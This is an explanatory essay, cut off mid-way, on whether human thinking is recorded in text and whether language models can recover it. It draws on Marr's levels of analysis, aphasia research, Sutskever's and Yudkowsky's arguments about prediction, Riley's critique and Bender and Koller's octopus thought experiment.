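# Does the human record contain human thinking, and can language models learn it from there?

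## The question, its three parts and its terms

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers train to predict text. People wrote most of that text, and a good part of it is left over from somebody thinking through a bill, a legal argument or whether to take a job. Researchers and journalists disagree about how much of that thinking a model can recover from the text.

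Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, doubts that language models can recover what matters in human thinking from the human record. He wrote in The Verge in November 2025, in a passage that Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* reproduces, that human thinking is "largely independent of human language". He sees little reason to expect better modelling of language to produce an intelligence that matches ours. James Somers argued nearly the opposite in The New Yorker. According to Newport's *When it Comes to AI*, Somers takes thinking to be the use of a compressed model of the world to predict what comes next, and he notes that language models seem to work in much the same way.

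### Three claims

Disputes of this kind tend to run three claims together.

1. Thought can occur without language.
2. The record that people leave carries information about their thought.
3. A learner that has only the record could recover the process of thinking from it.

The record is everything people have written, said, drawn, filmed or logged that developers can use to train a model. A product is what thinking leaves in the record, such as a sentence, a proof, a move or an answer. The process is the series of steps, conscious or not, that a mind or a model took to reach the product.

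There is good evidence that people can think without language. Most strikingly, people who lost their language to brain damage can still reason. But this doesn't settle whether the human record contains thinking, because even a record without language can carry information about wordless thought. Suppose a woman plans her route home without using words, even in her head, while her phone logs her position every few seconds. The log contains no language, but it carries a fair amount of information about her planning: on weekdays she leaves the main road just before the junction that jams at half past five, and on Sundays she stays on it. It is a separate question whether a learner could acquire the planning itself from thousands of such logs. It might learn to search a street map for the quickest route, as she perhaps does. It might equally learn to reproduce the turns drivers usually take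 at that hour, without any planning.

Even if all thinking were silent speech, people would still keep most of it to themselves, so that would not help the optimists.

Riley relies on a paper by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who hold that language reflects the sophistication of human thought and does not give rise to it. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley, argues that if language reflects thought, it must correlate with thought, so the two can use separate brain networks and still share information. That seems right, so brain anatomy alone doesn't show that the record contains no thinking. The reply then claims too much for written descriptions. It holds that a sufficiently detailed description of riding a bicycle lets a reader infer what knowing how to ride involves. Perhaps it does, but a reader who has inferred that one steers into the fall still can't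 ride. Riley also appeals to tacit knowledge, which is knowing how to do something without being able to say how, and this is a fair reason to doubt how much of a skill gets written down.

Experiments with models test some of these claims better than others. Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, in *The role of language in human and machine intelligence* (2025), call the abilities of language models an existence proof of what is, in principle, learnable from language. If a model trained only on text can do a task, then the text, together with whatever the network's design contributed, held enough information for doing it. The success does not show how the model does the task. A failure proves much less, since the information may be in the text and that model may have missed it.

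### Three degrees of likeness

One can recover a process more or less fully, and most of this literature uses distinctions drawn by David Marr (1982), who studied vision. He illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. The most abstract level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds, so it takes the pair (3, 4) to 7. Addition is the right operation because shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever the order of the goods, and expect returning an item to cancel its price.

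The next level down is the representation and the algorithm. The register might hold its numbers as Arabic numerals and add them from the right, carrying whenever a column exceeds 9. It could also hold them in binary, where thirty-seven is 100101. Each notation makes some facts obvious and others hard to see. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary numerals make it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. The lowest level is the hardware. Marr points out that a child who adds on paper from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the register, although the physical workings are quite different.

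This gives three degrees of likeness. Two systems have the same function if they produce the same results, the same procedure if they also follow the same steps, and the same mechanism if their physical workings match too. (Marr's top level covers slightly more than results, since it includes why the computation suits the task.) *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on consciousness in AI, illustrates the levels with sorting. A bubble sort swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order until none are left, while a merge sort orders small piles and combines them. Both turn the same shuffled list into the same ordered one, and either could be run as code on a laptop or carried out by a person with index cards.

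A model on computer chips shares no mechanism, in the strict sense, with a brain, so the open question is whether the two share a procedure. Function is far easier to test, but several linguists and psychologists objected to using it as a substitute for procedure in their commentaries on the work of Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that language models can teach linguists something. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report the objection, from Resnik and from Nair and Phillips, that a match with human behaviour does not by itself justify conclusions about the underlying algorithm. They answer that models are still a good source of hypotheses about the brain's procedure, a more modest use that does not require the model's procedure to be the same.

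### How developers train a language model

Training begins with a vast body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or parts of words). The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty for a poor prediction, known as the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really did come next. Over a whole text x₁, x₂, … the training procedure works to make this sum small:

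−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If a network gives the right token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. After each batch of text, an algorithm changes the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Its goal is accurate prediction, and any internal arrangement that predicts well can meet it.

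The result is a network that can continue any text but is not yet an assistant. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, Sutskever describes such a model as predicting how a random piece of text on the internet would continue, given its beginning. To turn the model into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, typically requests paired with good responses.

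The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a summer 2024 essay, describes the version behind ChatGPT. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and developers adjust the language model towards higher predicted scores. For mathematics, OpenAI also tried having people grade every step of a solution, and the resulting model reasoned better than one rewarded for its final answer. Laboratories now run a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems where a program, rather than a person, checks the answer.

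What a model learns from its own scored attempts does not come from anything people wrote, so a skill that looks human may have come from either the human record or this later training. Sutskever said in 2023 that the later training teaches a model how to behave but gives it no new knowledge. That was a reasonable description of training at the time, but it is doubtful for a model that has practised at length on checkable problems.

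A network of this type does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer, each token becomes input for those that follow, so the network can spread a long problem over many small steps. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that models were bad at multistep reasoning in their heads but quite good at it when they could think out loud. But Thomas Griffiths, a contributor to the symposium of Lupyan and colleagues, describes tasks on which the extra text makes performance worse.

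The same method applies to pictures, sound and video. Software cuts them into small pieces and turns each piece into numbers, and the network learns to predict pieces from other pieces or from accompanying words. Sutskever thinks a model can slowly learn from text some of what people learn by seeing, because it gets trillions of words. A person hears roughly a billion in a lifetime and badly needs vision as well. He thinks images speed up this learning and add things that text does not capture, and that a model could learn from video how bodies and objects move.

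### The argument from prediction

Sutskever also gave the plainest explanation of why learning to predict text might involve learning human thought. A sentence in a letter depends on what happened to the writer, what she wanted and what she believed about her reader. These causes leave regularities in the text. Some are shallow, such as the u that follows a q, but a network can use others only if it somehow keeps track of the causes. Training favours every gain in prediction, so a network that has learned the shallow regularities has to improve by representing more of what caused the text. Those causes include people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, and Sutskever told Patel that "all of those could be deduced from next-token prediction".

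He gave Huang the example of a detective novel that breaks off on the last page, just before the detective names the culprit. Predicting the next word well requires following the plot and the clues.

Modest early evidence came in 2017, when Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a network to predict the next character in a database of 82 million Amazon reviews. The New Atlantis recounts that the network also learned to tell angry reviews from happy ones, though it hadn't been trained to do so. According to Sutskever, a single unit inside the network corresponded to the sentiment.

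It is wrong to reply to Sutskever, as many do, that a system trained on strings of words can represent only facts about strings. Futrell and Mahowald compare this to concluding that people, who learn to speak from sound, can represent only patterns of sound.

A better reply concerns the word "well". The argument is strongest for a near-perfect predictor, but a real network has limited size and data, and its training stops before it gets that good. The argument does not establish which causes the network will have learned by then. A model could guess the culprit in a detective novel fairly well from genre conventions alone (the culprit is seldom the first suspect and has usually appeared by the third chapter). Representing a cause is also different from repeating it. The unit in Radford's network registered that a reviewer was annoyed without going through whatever had annoyed the reviewer.

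### Predicting a thinker and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, accepts Sutskever's picture of text as a shadow of the processes that caused it, and he draws from it a conclusion about this gap. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what somebody will write is a different task from writing it and can be much the harder of the two. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its family of language models.)

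Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author can easily multiply 89 by 97 on paper, but a predictor that reads from left to right reaches 8,633 first and has to find the factors. If the primes have a few hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no known method would let an ordinary computer factor the product in any reasonable time. Human errors are also easier to make than to predict. A person makes a slip without effort, but someone would have to know her very well to foresee which one. An actress who knew her that well could reproduce her slips without being prone to them herself. Similarly, someone asked for random words might say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no skill, but a mind that could give it a probability of 20 per cent in advance would be formidable. Yudkowsky concludes that it would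 be surprising if models trained on such a prediction task ended up thinking as people do.

Readers criticized the argument in the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. The main objection is that brains also work to reduce their errors in predicting sensory input. Doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet, so it makes no sense to call the model's task harder than "being an actual human". We also can't infer much about what a real network does from what an ideal predictor would have to do. Yudkowsky narrowed the claim in his reply, saying he had meant to rebut people who said that a model of human text can never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. The argument works against that view.

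The comparison of difficulty therefore seems to distract from the question of procedure, but the difference between the tasks still matters. A system can predict a thinker well without going through the thinker's steps. It may still go through them if they are the most efficient way to make the prediction, and one commenter suggested that networks might well come to represent mostly the same obvious things as brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* cautions that the word "predictor" does not settle the matter, because it describes the task in training. At that level of description, people are also predictors of their next sensation, but nobody thinks this explains how they do long division.

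### Two pupils and one answer

The underlying difficulty is underdetermination. Different processes can yield the same products, and when they do, the products alone are not enough to identify the process.

A teacher asks two pupils for 17 × 6, and both say 102. Anna knows it by heart. Ben splits 17 into 10 and 7, multiplies each by 6, and adds 60 and 42. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which pupil worked it out, and a thousand more copies of "17 × 6 = 102" would not help.

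Other evidence might distinguish Anna from Ben. Anna probably answers faster, and her time should not depend much on whether the final addition in Ben's method involves a carry. If she makes a mistake, she may give a neighbouring answer from the table, such as 119, which is 17 × 7. If Ben misremembers 7 × 6 as 48, he will say 108. Asking for 17 × 23 separates them more clearly, because Anna has no answer to recall, while Ben can still add 340 and 51. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend studying models through response times and patterns of error too, because psychologists have long used these to infer procedures they could not observe.

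Ku and colleagues' best example is a counting task in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had to say how many letters a list contained. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29. Somebody counting one by one would find the two lists about equally hard. The likely reason for the gap, they suggest, is that the number 30 is more common in text than the number 29. Newer models may well count properly, but the same method can still be used to test them.

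These tests rule out some candidates but seldom leave only one. A third pupil, Carla, takes 6 × 20 and subtracts 18. She also answers 102 and can also do 17 × 23, so telling her from Ben takes a further comparison, in which 19 × 6 should be easier for her and 12 × 6 easier for him. A richer record also helps, such as an exercise book that contains "60 + 42" rather than only a list of answers. But Anna may have written that line because the teacher gives marks for showing the work. Written reasoning, including a model's chain of thought, is also a product and can differ from the process that led to the answer.

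Learners face the same ambiguity, since several procedures may fit all their training data. Futrell and Mahowald describe a case in which McCoy and colleagues (2018) trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" Two rules fit such pairs. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Only new cases could show which rule a network had learned. Given "The dog that is barking can swim", for example, the first rule produces "Is the dog that barking can swim?" McCoy's networks learned this word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) later trained models on the same data with a different objective, and those models learned the main-clause rule, which follows the structure of the sentence.

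Matching models to people more closely does not remove the problem. Psychologists of language often estimate how hard a word is to read by its surprisal, the same negative logarithm that serves as the loss in training. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) observes that a researcher who picks the model whose surprisal values best fit human data has picked one of many possible algorithms, often without knowing what it computes to produce those values. A test also does not always measure the same thing in people and models. Sean Trott, another contributor to the symposium of Lupyan and colleagues, warns that a task designed to show whether people can reason about false beliefs may measure something else when a language model takes it.

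We can say that a model's procedure differs from the human one only if we know the human one, and in many domains nobody has established it. Researchers have long inferred from people's behaviour that the mind works by rules over symbols, somewhat as algebra does. Neural networks now behave in similar ways, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that this undermines much of the evidence for that view.

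A particular case of human thinking and a particular model therefore raise four questions, and they need different kinds of evidence:

1. What thinking took place? This is a matter for psychology and neuroscience, and sometimes for the people who did the thinking.
2. How much of it entered the record? The answer depends on what people wrote down or a device logged, and on what they left out.
3. What did the model recover? Performance on new cases bears on this, as does inspection of the network's internal activity.
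4. Is that the human procedure, or another one with similar results? Here one needs timings, errors and cases on which the candidate procedures would give different answers.

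## People who reason without language, and what follows for language models

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, most often from a stroke. In severe cases a person can neither build a sentence nor understand one. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review two decades of evidence that people with this kind of damage can still think, which they should not be able to do if people think in language. They conclude that adults don't need language for any form of thought that researchers have tested so far. Riley built his case against language models on this paper.

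### Three men who could still subtract

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with extensive damage to the left hemisphere's language regions. All three were graduates, and one had been a professor of mathematics. They now spoke in broken phrases. They still understood single words such as "lion", "hunted" and "man", but they could not tell "the lion hunted the man" from "the man hunted the lion". They scored no better than chance on sentences like these, which make sense either way round, and on judging whether a written sentence was grammatical.

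In Scientific American's *Math without Words*, Varley said that earlier case studies had already described people with aphasia who could calculate. Her group took the new step of setting sums built like the sentences. The expressions 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 differ only in order, like the sentences about the lion and the man. The three men had no trouble with these sums. They also coped with brackets, where the answer depends on the grouping: 2 × (3 + 4) is 14, but (2 × 3) + 4 is 10. Yet they could not solve "seven minus two" when it was written in words, according to Mind Hacks' *maths ability without language skills* (2005).

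That last contrast is the most telling part of the study, because someone who had to turn a sum into an inner sentence before solving it would lose subtraction along with grammar. The men's results therefore count against the idea that "mathematical expressions are translated into a language format", as the researchers put it (quoted in Mind Hacks, *Abstract structure need not be based on language*, 2005).

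The study had only three patients, but one man who has lost his grammar and can still subtract is enough to show that an adult can subtract without grammar. Brannon (2005), in *The independence of language and mathematical reasoning*, limits the claim of independence to adults. According to The Psychologist, the men were not brain-damaged from birth, so they may have needed language to learn mathematics. One of them, a former professor, had certainly heard a lot of mathematics explained. The men also kept the meanings of many words, so the study is better evidence about grammar than about vocabulary.

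Studies of other patients extend the finding beyond arithmetic. Fedorenko and colleagues cite cases of people with severe aphasia who could reason about causes, solve logical problems, find their way around and follow instructions given without words. Apperly and colleagues (2006) tested a patient with badly impaired grammar on questions about false beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs, such as where Tom thinks Sarah will look for the keys. The patient did as well as people without brain damage.

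None of these people could have explained their reasoning in a sentence. The researchers learned of it from its products: written digits and choices in tasks that need no speech. So thinking without grammar can enter a record, though a correct answer to 59 − 13 does not show how the man worked it out.

### What the scanner adds

Functional magnetic resonance imaging measures changes in blood oxygen caused by the activity of nearby brain cells. To find a person's language areas, researchers compare her brain activity while she reads sentences with her activity during a similar-looking task that involves no language. The areas that respond more to the sentences make up her language network, which lies mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere.

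These areas respond most to a sentence such as "A girl is playing in the sand", less to a list of unconnected words and least to invented words like "blunker" and "stowlaf". Fedorenko and colleagues take the drop from sentences to word lists as a sign that the network handles sentence structure, and the drop from word lists to invented words as a sign that it handles word meanings. The network responds to speech, writing and signing, and is active when people produce language as well as when they understand it. It therefore seems to hold people's general knowledge of their language and to do more than control the mouth or process sound.

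Once researchers have located a person's language network, they can test whether it responds to other tasks. It is largely inactive when people do arithmetic, work through formal logic or read computer code. These tasks instead engage what neuroscientists call the multiple demand network, a set of areas that respond to many kinds of difficult tasks. Damage to this network impairs people's ability to solve new problems. The result for code is perhaps the most surprising, since a program has its own words and grammar. Reasoning about what other people believe engages another set of areas, the theory of mind network.

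The language network is not always quiet during nonverbal tasks. When Ivanova and colleagues (2021) showed people pictures of events and asked about their meaning, the network responded, though less than it did to sentences describing the same events. Yet people with severe aphasia did the task as well as anyone else. A brain area can therefore be active during a task that does not depend on it. Imaging alone cannot show which areas a kind of thinking requires, so the patients' performance is stronger evidence.

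People can also keep their language when their reasoning is impaired. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language, and some people with brain injuries reason badly but speak well. These cases are a good reason not to treat fluent text from a language model as proof that the model reasons, but they don't show that it doesn't reason.

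Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, who hold that language serves mainly thought and only secondarily communication, can object that all these tests concern the language people use with one another. Patients might lose access to words and sentences while an inner system of combination survives. That is possible, but Fedorenko and colleagues observe that the network they study is already independent of speech and hearing, as Chomsky's abstract system is supposed to be. If the inner system is separate from that network too, it is unclear why we should call it language. Chomsky also argues that ambiguity would be a defect in a tool for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that it lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows, whereas our thoughts do not seem ambiguous to us.

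### What language may have done earlier

Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, accept that language has its own areas in the brain but deny that this makes thought independent of language. Some of their evidence comes from patients who did worse than Varley's three. Baldo and colleagues (2015) found that people with aphasia had impaired reasoning on tests that use no words. In an older study, patients had difficulty focusing on one feature of an object and ignoring the rest, which is necessary for seeing that cherries and bricks are similar in colour.

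The evidence on number skills is also mixed. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports a strong relationship between language and exact number skills in people with brain damage. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* describes another group of people with aphasia. Four did well on most number tasks, two were severely impaired, and the rest either had milder difficulties across the tasks or did well on some and poorly on others. But these tasks were counting and converting between number words and digits, so they partly tested language. Varley's men, who could not read "seven minus two", might well have struggled with them.

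Fedorenko and colleagues attribute the loss of both language and reasoning in some patients to the closeness of the brain areas that support them, since a stroke can easily damage both. This explanation is plausible, and it means that a poor average among patients does not refute the conclusion drawn from those who reason well. But it does not rule out that language helps people reason better, even if they can reason without it.

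The evidence from childhood is harder for them to explain. Some deaf children have hearing parents who know no sign language, so they grow up with almost no language. According to the studies that Lupyan et al. cite, they struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding that others can hold false beliefs. Adults who lose language to a stroke mostly still understand that others can hold false beliefs. Lupyan et al. suggest that people need language to develop this understanding, since they mainly find out what others think by being told. Similarly, people who have no number words find it hard to keep track of exact quantities, even if everyone around them counts.

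Fedorenko and colleagues also cite deaf people in this situation, but to support the opposite conclusion. Such people can still learn mathematics, reason about chains of causes and acquire a rich knowledge of the world, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Both descriptions can be true. Fedorenko and colleagues explain the harm by saying that language is a critical source of information about the world, and that the children miss out on it. This is an adequate defence of their view of the brain, but it is also a large concession about what a model could learn from text, because a child can only miss information in language if language contains it.

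Lupyan et al. also rely on experiments with healthy adults. People learn a new category more easily if it has a name, even when their other experience of it is the same. They become worse at learning rules and at attending to a single feature if an experimenter interferes with their use of language during the task. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that some of these effects cannot be traced with certainty to the language network. This is a reasonable objection to the interference experiments, since a person who has to keep repeating words is also busier, but it applies less to the experiments with names.

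Lupyan et al. think language and reasoning sit in different parts of the brain because practice makes the handling of sounds and grammar specialized, so that it eventually occupies areas of its own. Areas that are separate in an adult may have shaped one another during development, and they may still interact. For example, vision is not a linguistic process, but hearing a word can make people notice an object they would otherwise have missed. Lupyan et al. claim that people form better internal models of the world by using distinctions their language supplies, not that people think or see in words. People who can still reason after losing language may therefore have learned to reason with its help, just as a man who learned his way round a city from a map can still find the station after losing the map.

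### Riley's inference

Riley's essay in The Verge goes from the brain to language models in roughly five steps.

1. People who lose language can still think, and healthy people reason with parts of the brain outside the language network.
2. Language is chiefly a tool for sharing thoughts with others.
3. A language model finds correlations among words and uses them to predict more words, so it is a model of language.
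4. Such a system can therefore reproduce the communicative side of language but not the separate process of thinking.
5. More text and more computing power will not turn it into a general intelligence.

The first two steps follow Fedorenko and colleagues closely, and the third is a fair but compressed description of pretraining. The fourth doesn't follow, because "language" changes meaning along the way. In the first step it means the brain's machinery for words and sentences, while in the third it means billions of actual sentences, with everything their writers put into them. A court transcript contains much of the judge's reasoning, even though the stenographer and her machine took no part in it. To reach the fourth step, Riley would need to show that a system trained on sentences can learn to do only what the language network does, and the evidence from patients and brain scans doesn't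 bear on that.

The paper he relies on, by Fedorenko and colleagues, supports the opposite view. It describes language as a powerful means of passing knowledge from one generation to the next. *The Larger Language Mistake* builds its reply on their remark that language reflects thought, and also draws on their findings about grammar. Languages, for instance, tend to keep related words close together. In the sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between related words, counted in places, add up to 13. The total is 15 in Japanese word order, and 20 and 22 in two orders that languages rarely use. Related words are harder to process when they are far apart, so grammar reflects something about the minds that use it.

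But those traces come from the limits of memory in speaking and listening, and they would appear in a list of false statements as much as in a proof. A better case for Riley's critics rests on the content of what people say and write, such as the reasons in a judgment or the steps of a calculation. How much of their reasoning people write down varies enormously, and no general fact about language can tell us how much.

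Riley also argues that a person without speech can still reason and fall in love, but that nothing remains of a language model without language. *The Larger Language Mistake* replies that nothing remains of a brain without neural activity either. A closer comparison improves on this reply. The stroke patient had decades of language before losing it, so the patient's counterpart is a trained model whose language processing has been damaged. A model that never saw any text resembles a person who never had any experience.

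AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *The LLM Language Network*. They used the neuroscientists' method to look in 18 language models for units that respond more to sentences than to strings of invented words. Switching these units off made the models drastically worse at language tasks, while switching off randomly chosen units had no such effect. Some models also had units specialized for reasoning or social understanding, but this varied a great deal between models. A full parallel with Varley's study would also test whether a model with its language units switched off can still calculate 59 − 13 when the problem is written in digits. Even without that test, this division of labour is hard to reconcile with the view that networks trained on text can contain only a language network.

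Riley answered his critics in his newsletter, sorting them into two camps. He called those who say that written language encodes thought "wing flappers", and those who expect to reach general intelligence by combining language models with other kinds of system "cognitive pluralists". He replied to the wing flappers that some knowledge is tacit, so writing is "an expansive yet ultimately limited database of knowledge." This is surely right, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in the essay. If writing does contain knowledge, the question becomes which parts of human thinking are missing from it.

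He added that intelligence is a vague notion, so the human brain is the best standard we have for judging machines, especially since it inspired artificial neural networks. The brain is a reasonable standard for whether a model thinks as humans do, but it is less clear why a machine would have to meet that standard to reason. Riley restates his position as the claim that scaling up linguistic data "will not be sufficient to deliver omniscient robots", which most of his critics could accept.

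### Fluency and what lies beyond it

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (June 2024), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues offered a more careful way to apply the neuroscience to models by distinguishing two abilities. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as which verb form goes with a plural noun. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and a grasp of what other people have in mind. In people, the language network supplies formal competence, while functional competence also requires other brain networks. Models at the time had largely mastered formal competence but were uneven in functional competence.

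A system could in principle use language fluently without being able to reason. In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) imagines such a "fluent idiot". Asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it gives the perfectly grammatical but useless reply that birds build nests in many states. Rothschild thinks language models are clearly not like this. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side, unless friction or an obstacle stopped it, and might fall off. He offers this as an illustration, not an experiment, and grants that models of that period were weak at logic, mathematics and long arguments.

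Lupyan et al. object instead to what people infer from the distinction. A model probably uses different mechanisms to make verbs agree with nouns and to diagnose a patient from a list of symptoms. It would still be a mistake to conclude that its diagnoses are independent of language, because it learned medicine from text. This is probably the best short answer to Riley. The distinction is still a useful guide to testing, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model can reason has to test its reasoning and should ignore how well it writes.

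In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues studied how the two abilities develop. At 34 points during training, they measured how well the activity inside models of eight sizes matched recordings from the human language network. The match improved along with formal competence. It was less closely connected with functional competence, which continued to grow as training went on. So learning to predict text seems to produce something that resembles the language network and then, with more training, abilities that go beyond what that network does in people. A comparison with the language network cannot show whether those further abilities work the way human reasoning does.

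Since then models have improved most visibly at long chains of reasoning. Lupyan et al. note that a chain of thought makes many tasks easier for a model, without additional training on pictures or other material. Rothschild added a note to his paper in 2026 saying that the newer reasoning models support his conclusions. These models do support the view that language is a useful medium for reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that the reasoning came from the human record, because developers used a great deal of reinforcement learning to produce them.

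### Vocabulary as the work of many minds

Lupyan et al. propose that vocabulary is one place where language carries the structure of thought. Hardly anyone could invent a system of number words on their own, but almost every child in a society that has one learns it easily. The same goes for thousands of other words, each marking a distinction that earlier speakers found worth making. On this view, a child who learns a language acquires ready-made abstractions, and so does a network that learns to predict text.

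Fedorenko and colleagues provide some support for this when they report that languages balance having few categories against having informative ones. A language could use a single word for all relatives, which would be easy to learn but tell the listener little, or a separate word for every position in the family tree. Real systems of kinship terms are close to the best available compromise, and vocabularies are richest in the areas that matter most to their speakers. Fedorenko and colleagues count this as evidence that language is built for communication, but it is equally evidence that a vocabulary contains information about what its speakers needed to tell apart.

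Rothschild explains why such abstractions should matter so much to a machine. He starts by observing that, as of 2024, only AI systems trained extensively on natural language were good at general reasoning. By this he means reasoning that combines information about, say, physical objects, numbers and other people's aims. Systems without language could recognize faces or play Go superbly, but each was limited to its own task.

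His explanation is that language makes general inference computationally manageable. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video take up nearly as much storage as *War and Peace*. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" needs about 200 bits, while fifteen seconds of video showing the theft need about 12 million. Most of the extra detail in the video is irrelevant to what the owner should do next. A network that predicts video has to learn which features of the scene matter, while one that predicts text receives a description whose writer has already selected them.

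The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that language is compressed because speech is slow, and that thought doesn't need to be compressed because the brain's internal connections can carry plenty of information. Rothschild replies that drawing conclusions from information also takes effort, and takes less if somebody has removed the irrelevant parts. He does not say that people need language to reason, and he regards his view as compatible with the findings about aphasia. He also warns against inferring too much about people from the success of models. A child has evolved capacities and rich sensory experience, and probably learns about objects, agents and causes largely without words.

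His observation about AI is weakened as evidence because the history of AI wasn't a designed experiment. Developers may have put more effort into text, or found better methods for it sooner. Rothschild does say what would prove him wrong. One example would be a system with no training on language that continued videos in a way that showed a good grasp of causes, people's aims and numbers. Another would be a system that learned new video games about as fast as people do.

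Lupyan et al. propose a more direct test, which is to train some networks on language and others only on non-linguistic data, then compare them on wordless versions of the same tasks. They expect the networks without language to develop the kinds of intelligence that animals have, but to struggle with analogies, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and learning a wide range of skills that have nothing to do with survival.

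A fair comparison would be difficult. If both networks receive the same number of bits, one gets a long novel and the other gets half a minute of low-quality video. If they receive records of the same number of events, the network trained on video has far more data to process. The non-linguistic data would also need careful selection, because people in videos talk, street scenes are full of signs, and someone chose where to point the camera.

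The test would also leave out how people did things, which matters for recovering human thinking. Compression is useful because it discards detail, but that detail is often the method. For example, "Your bicycle has been stolen" is all the owner needs to ring the insurance company, but it is no help to somebody who wants to know how the thief opened the lock.

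## What text carries about the world: the octopus argument and knowledge of colour

The owner who reads "your bicycle has been stolen" already knows what a bicycle is. A language model has only other sentences about bicycles to learn from, and some linguists argue that it could read any number of them without learning what the word means. If they are right, it is hard to see how a model could recover people's thinking, since people mostly think about things rather than words.

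### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), make this argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps into the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A says. He then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

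While A chats about her day, O does well, because such messages only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the building instructions and asks how it went. O has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he can't build it. He replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied with this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O fails here, and A would discover the deception if she had time.

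The argument depends on two definitions. Form is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between a form and what a speaker uses it to get across, which usually concerns something outside language. The argument then runs:

1. A language model's training data consist only of form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something that is not language.
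3. Form alone does not contain enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. To support it, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run, and then asking it to run one. They also imagine training a model on a lot of English text and many photographs, but never a photograph with its caption, and then asking it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that both tests are absurdly unfair, and say that this is their point, because the training data lack what the tests require. They think more text would not help, because people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many replies.

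They also point out that children don't learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. Toddlers learn a new word from somebody who is attending to the same object as they are, but not from a speaker they can't see. This is good evidence about how children learn but weaker evidence about what a text contains, because a child watching television hears far fewer words than the trillions a model is trained on, and may stop paying attention.

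Bender and Koller claim that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, which seems right. They also claim that his ignorance must eventually show in his messages, and this has held up poorly. When they typed A's plea about the bear into GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" But in 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

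This is fairly easy to explain, because O has overheard only two people, whereas a model has been trained on carpentry manuals, physics textbooks and many accounts of encounters with bears. The claim about infinitely many replies also assumes that a learner without meaning can only store answers. But a network trained to predict text can learn how descriptions relate ropes, levers and weights, and combine what it has learned to answer a question nobody has asked before.

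*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a 2022 survey of the field, which predates the current generation of models. About half of the researchers who answered thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

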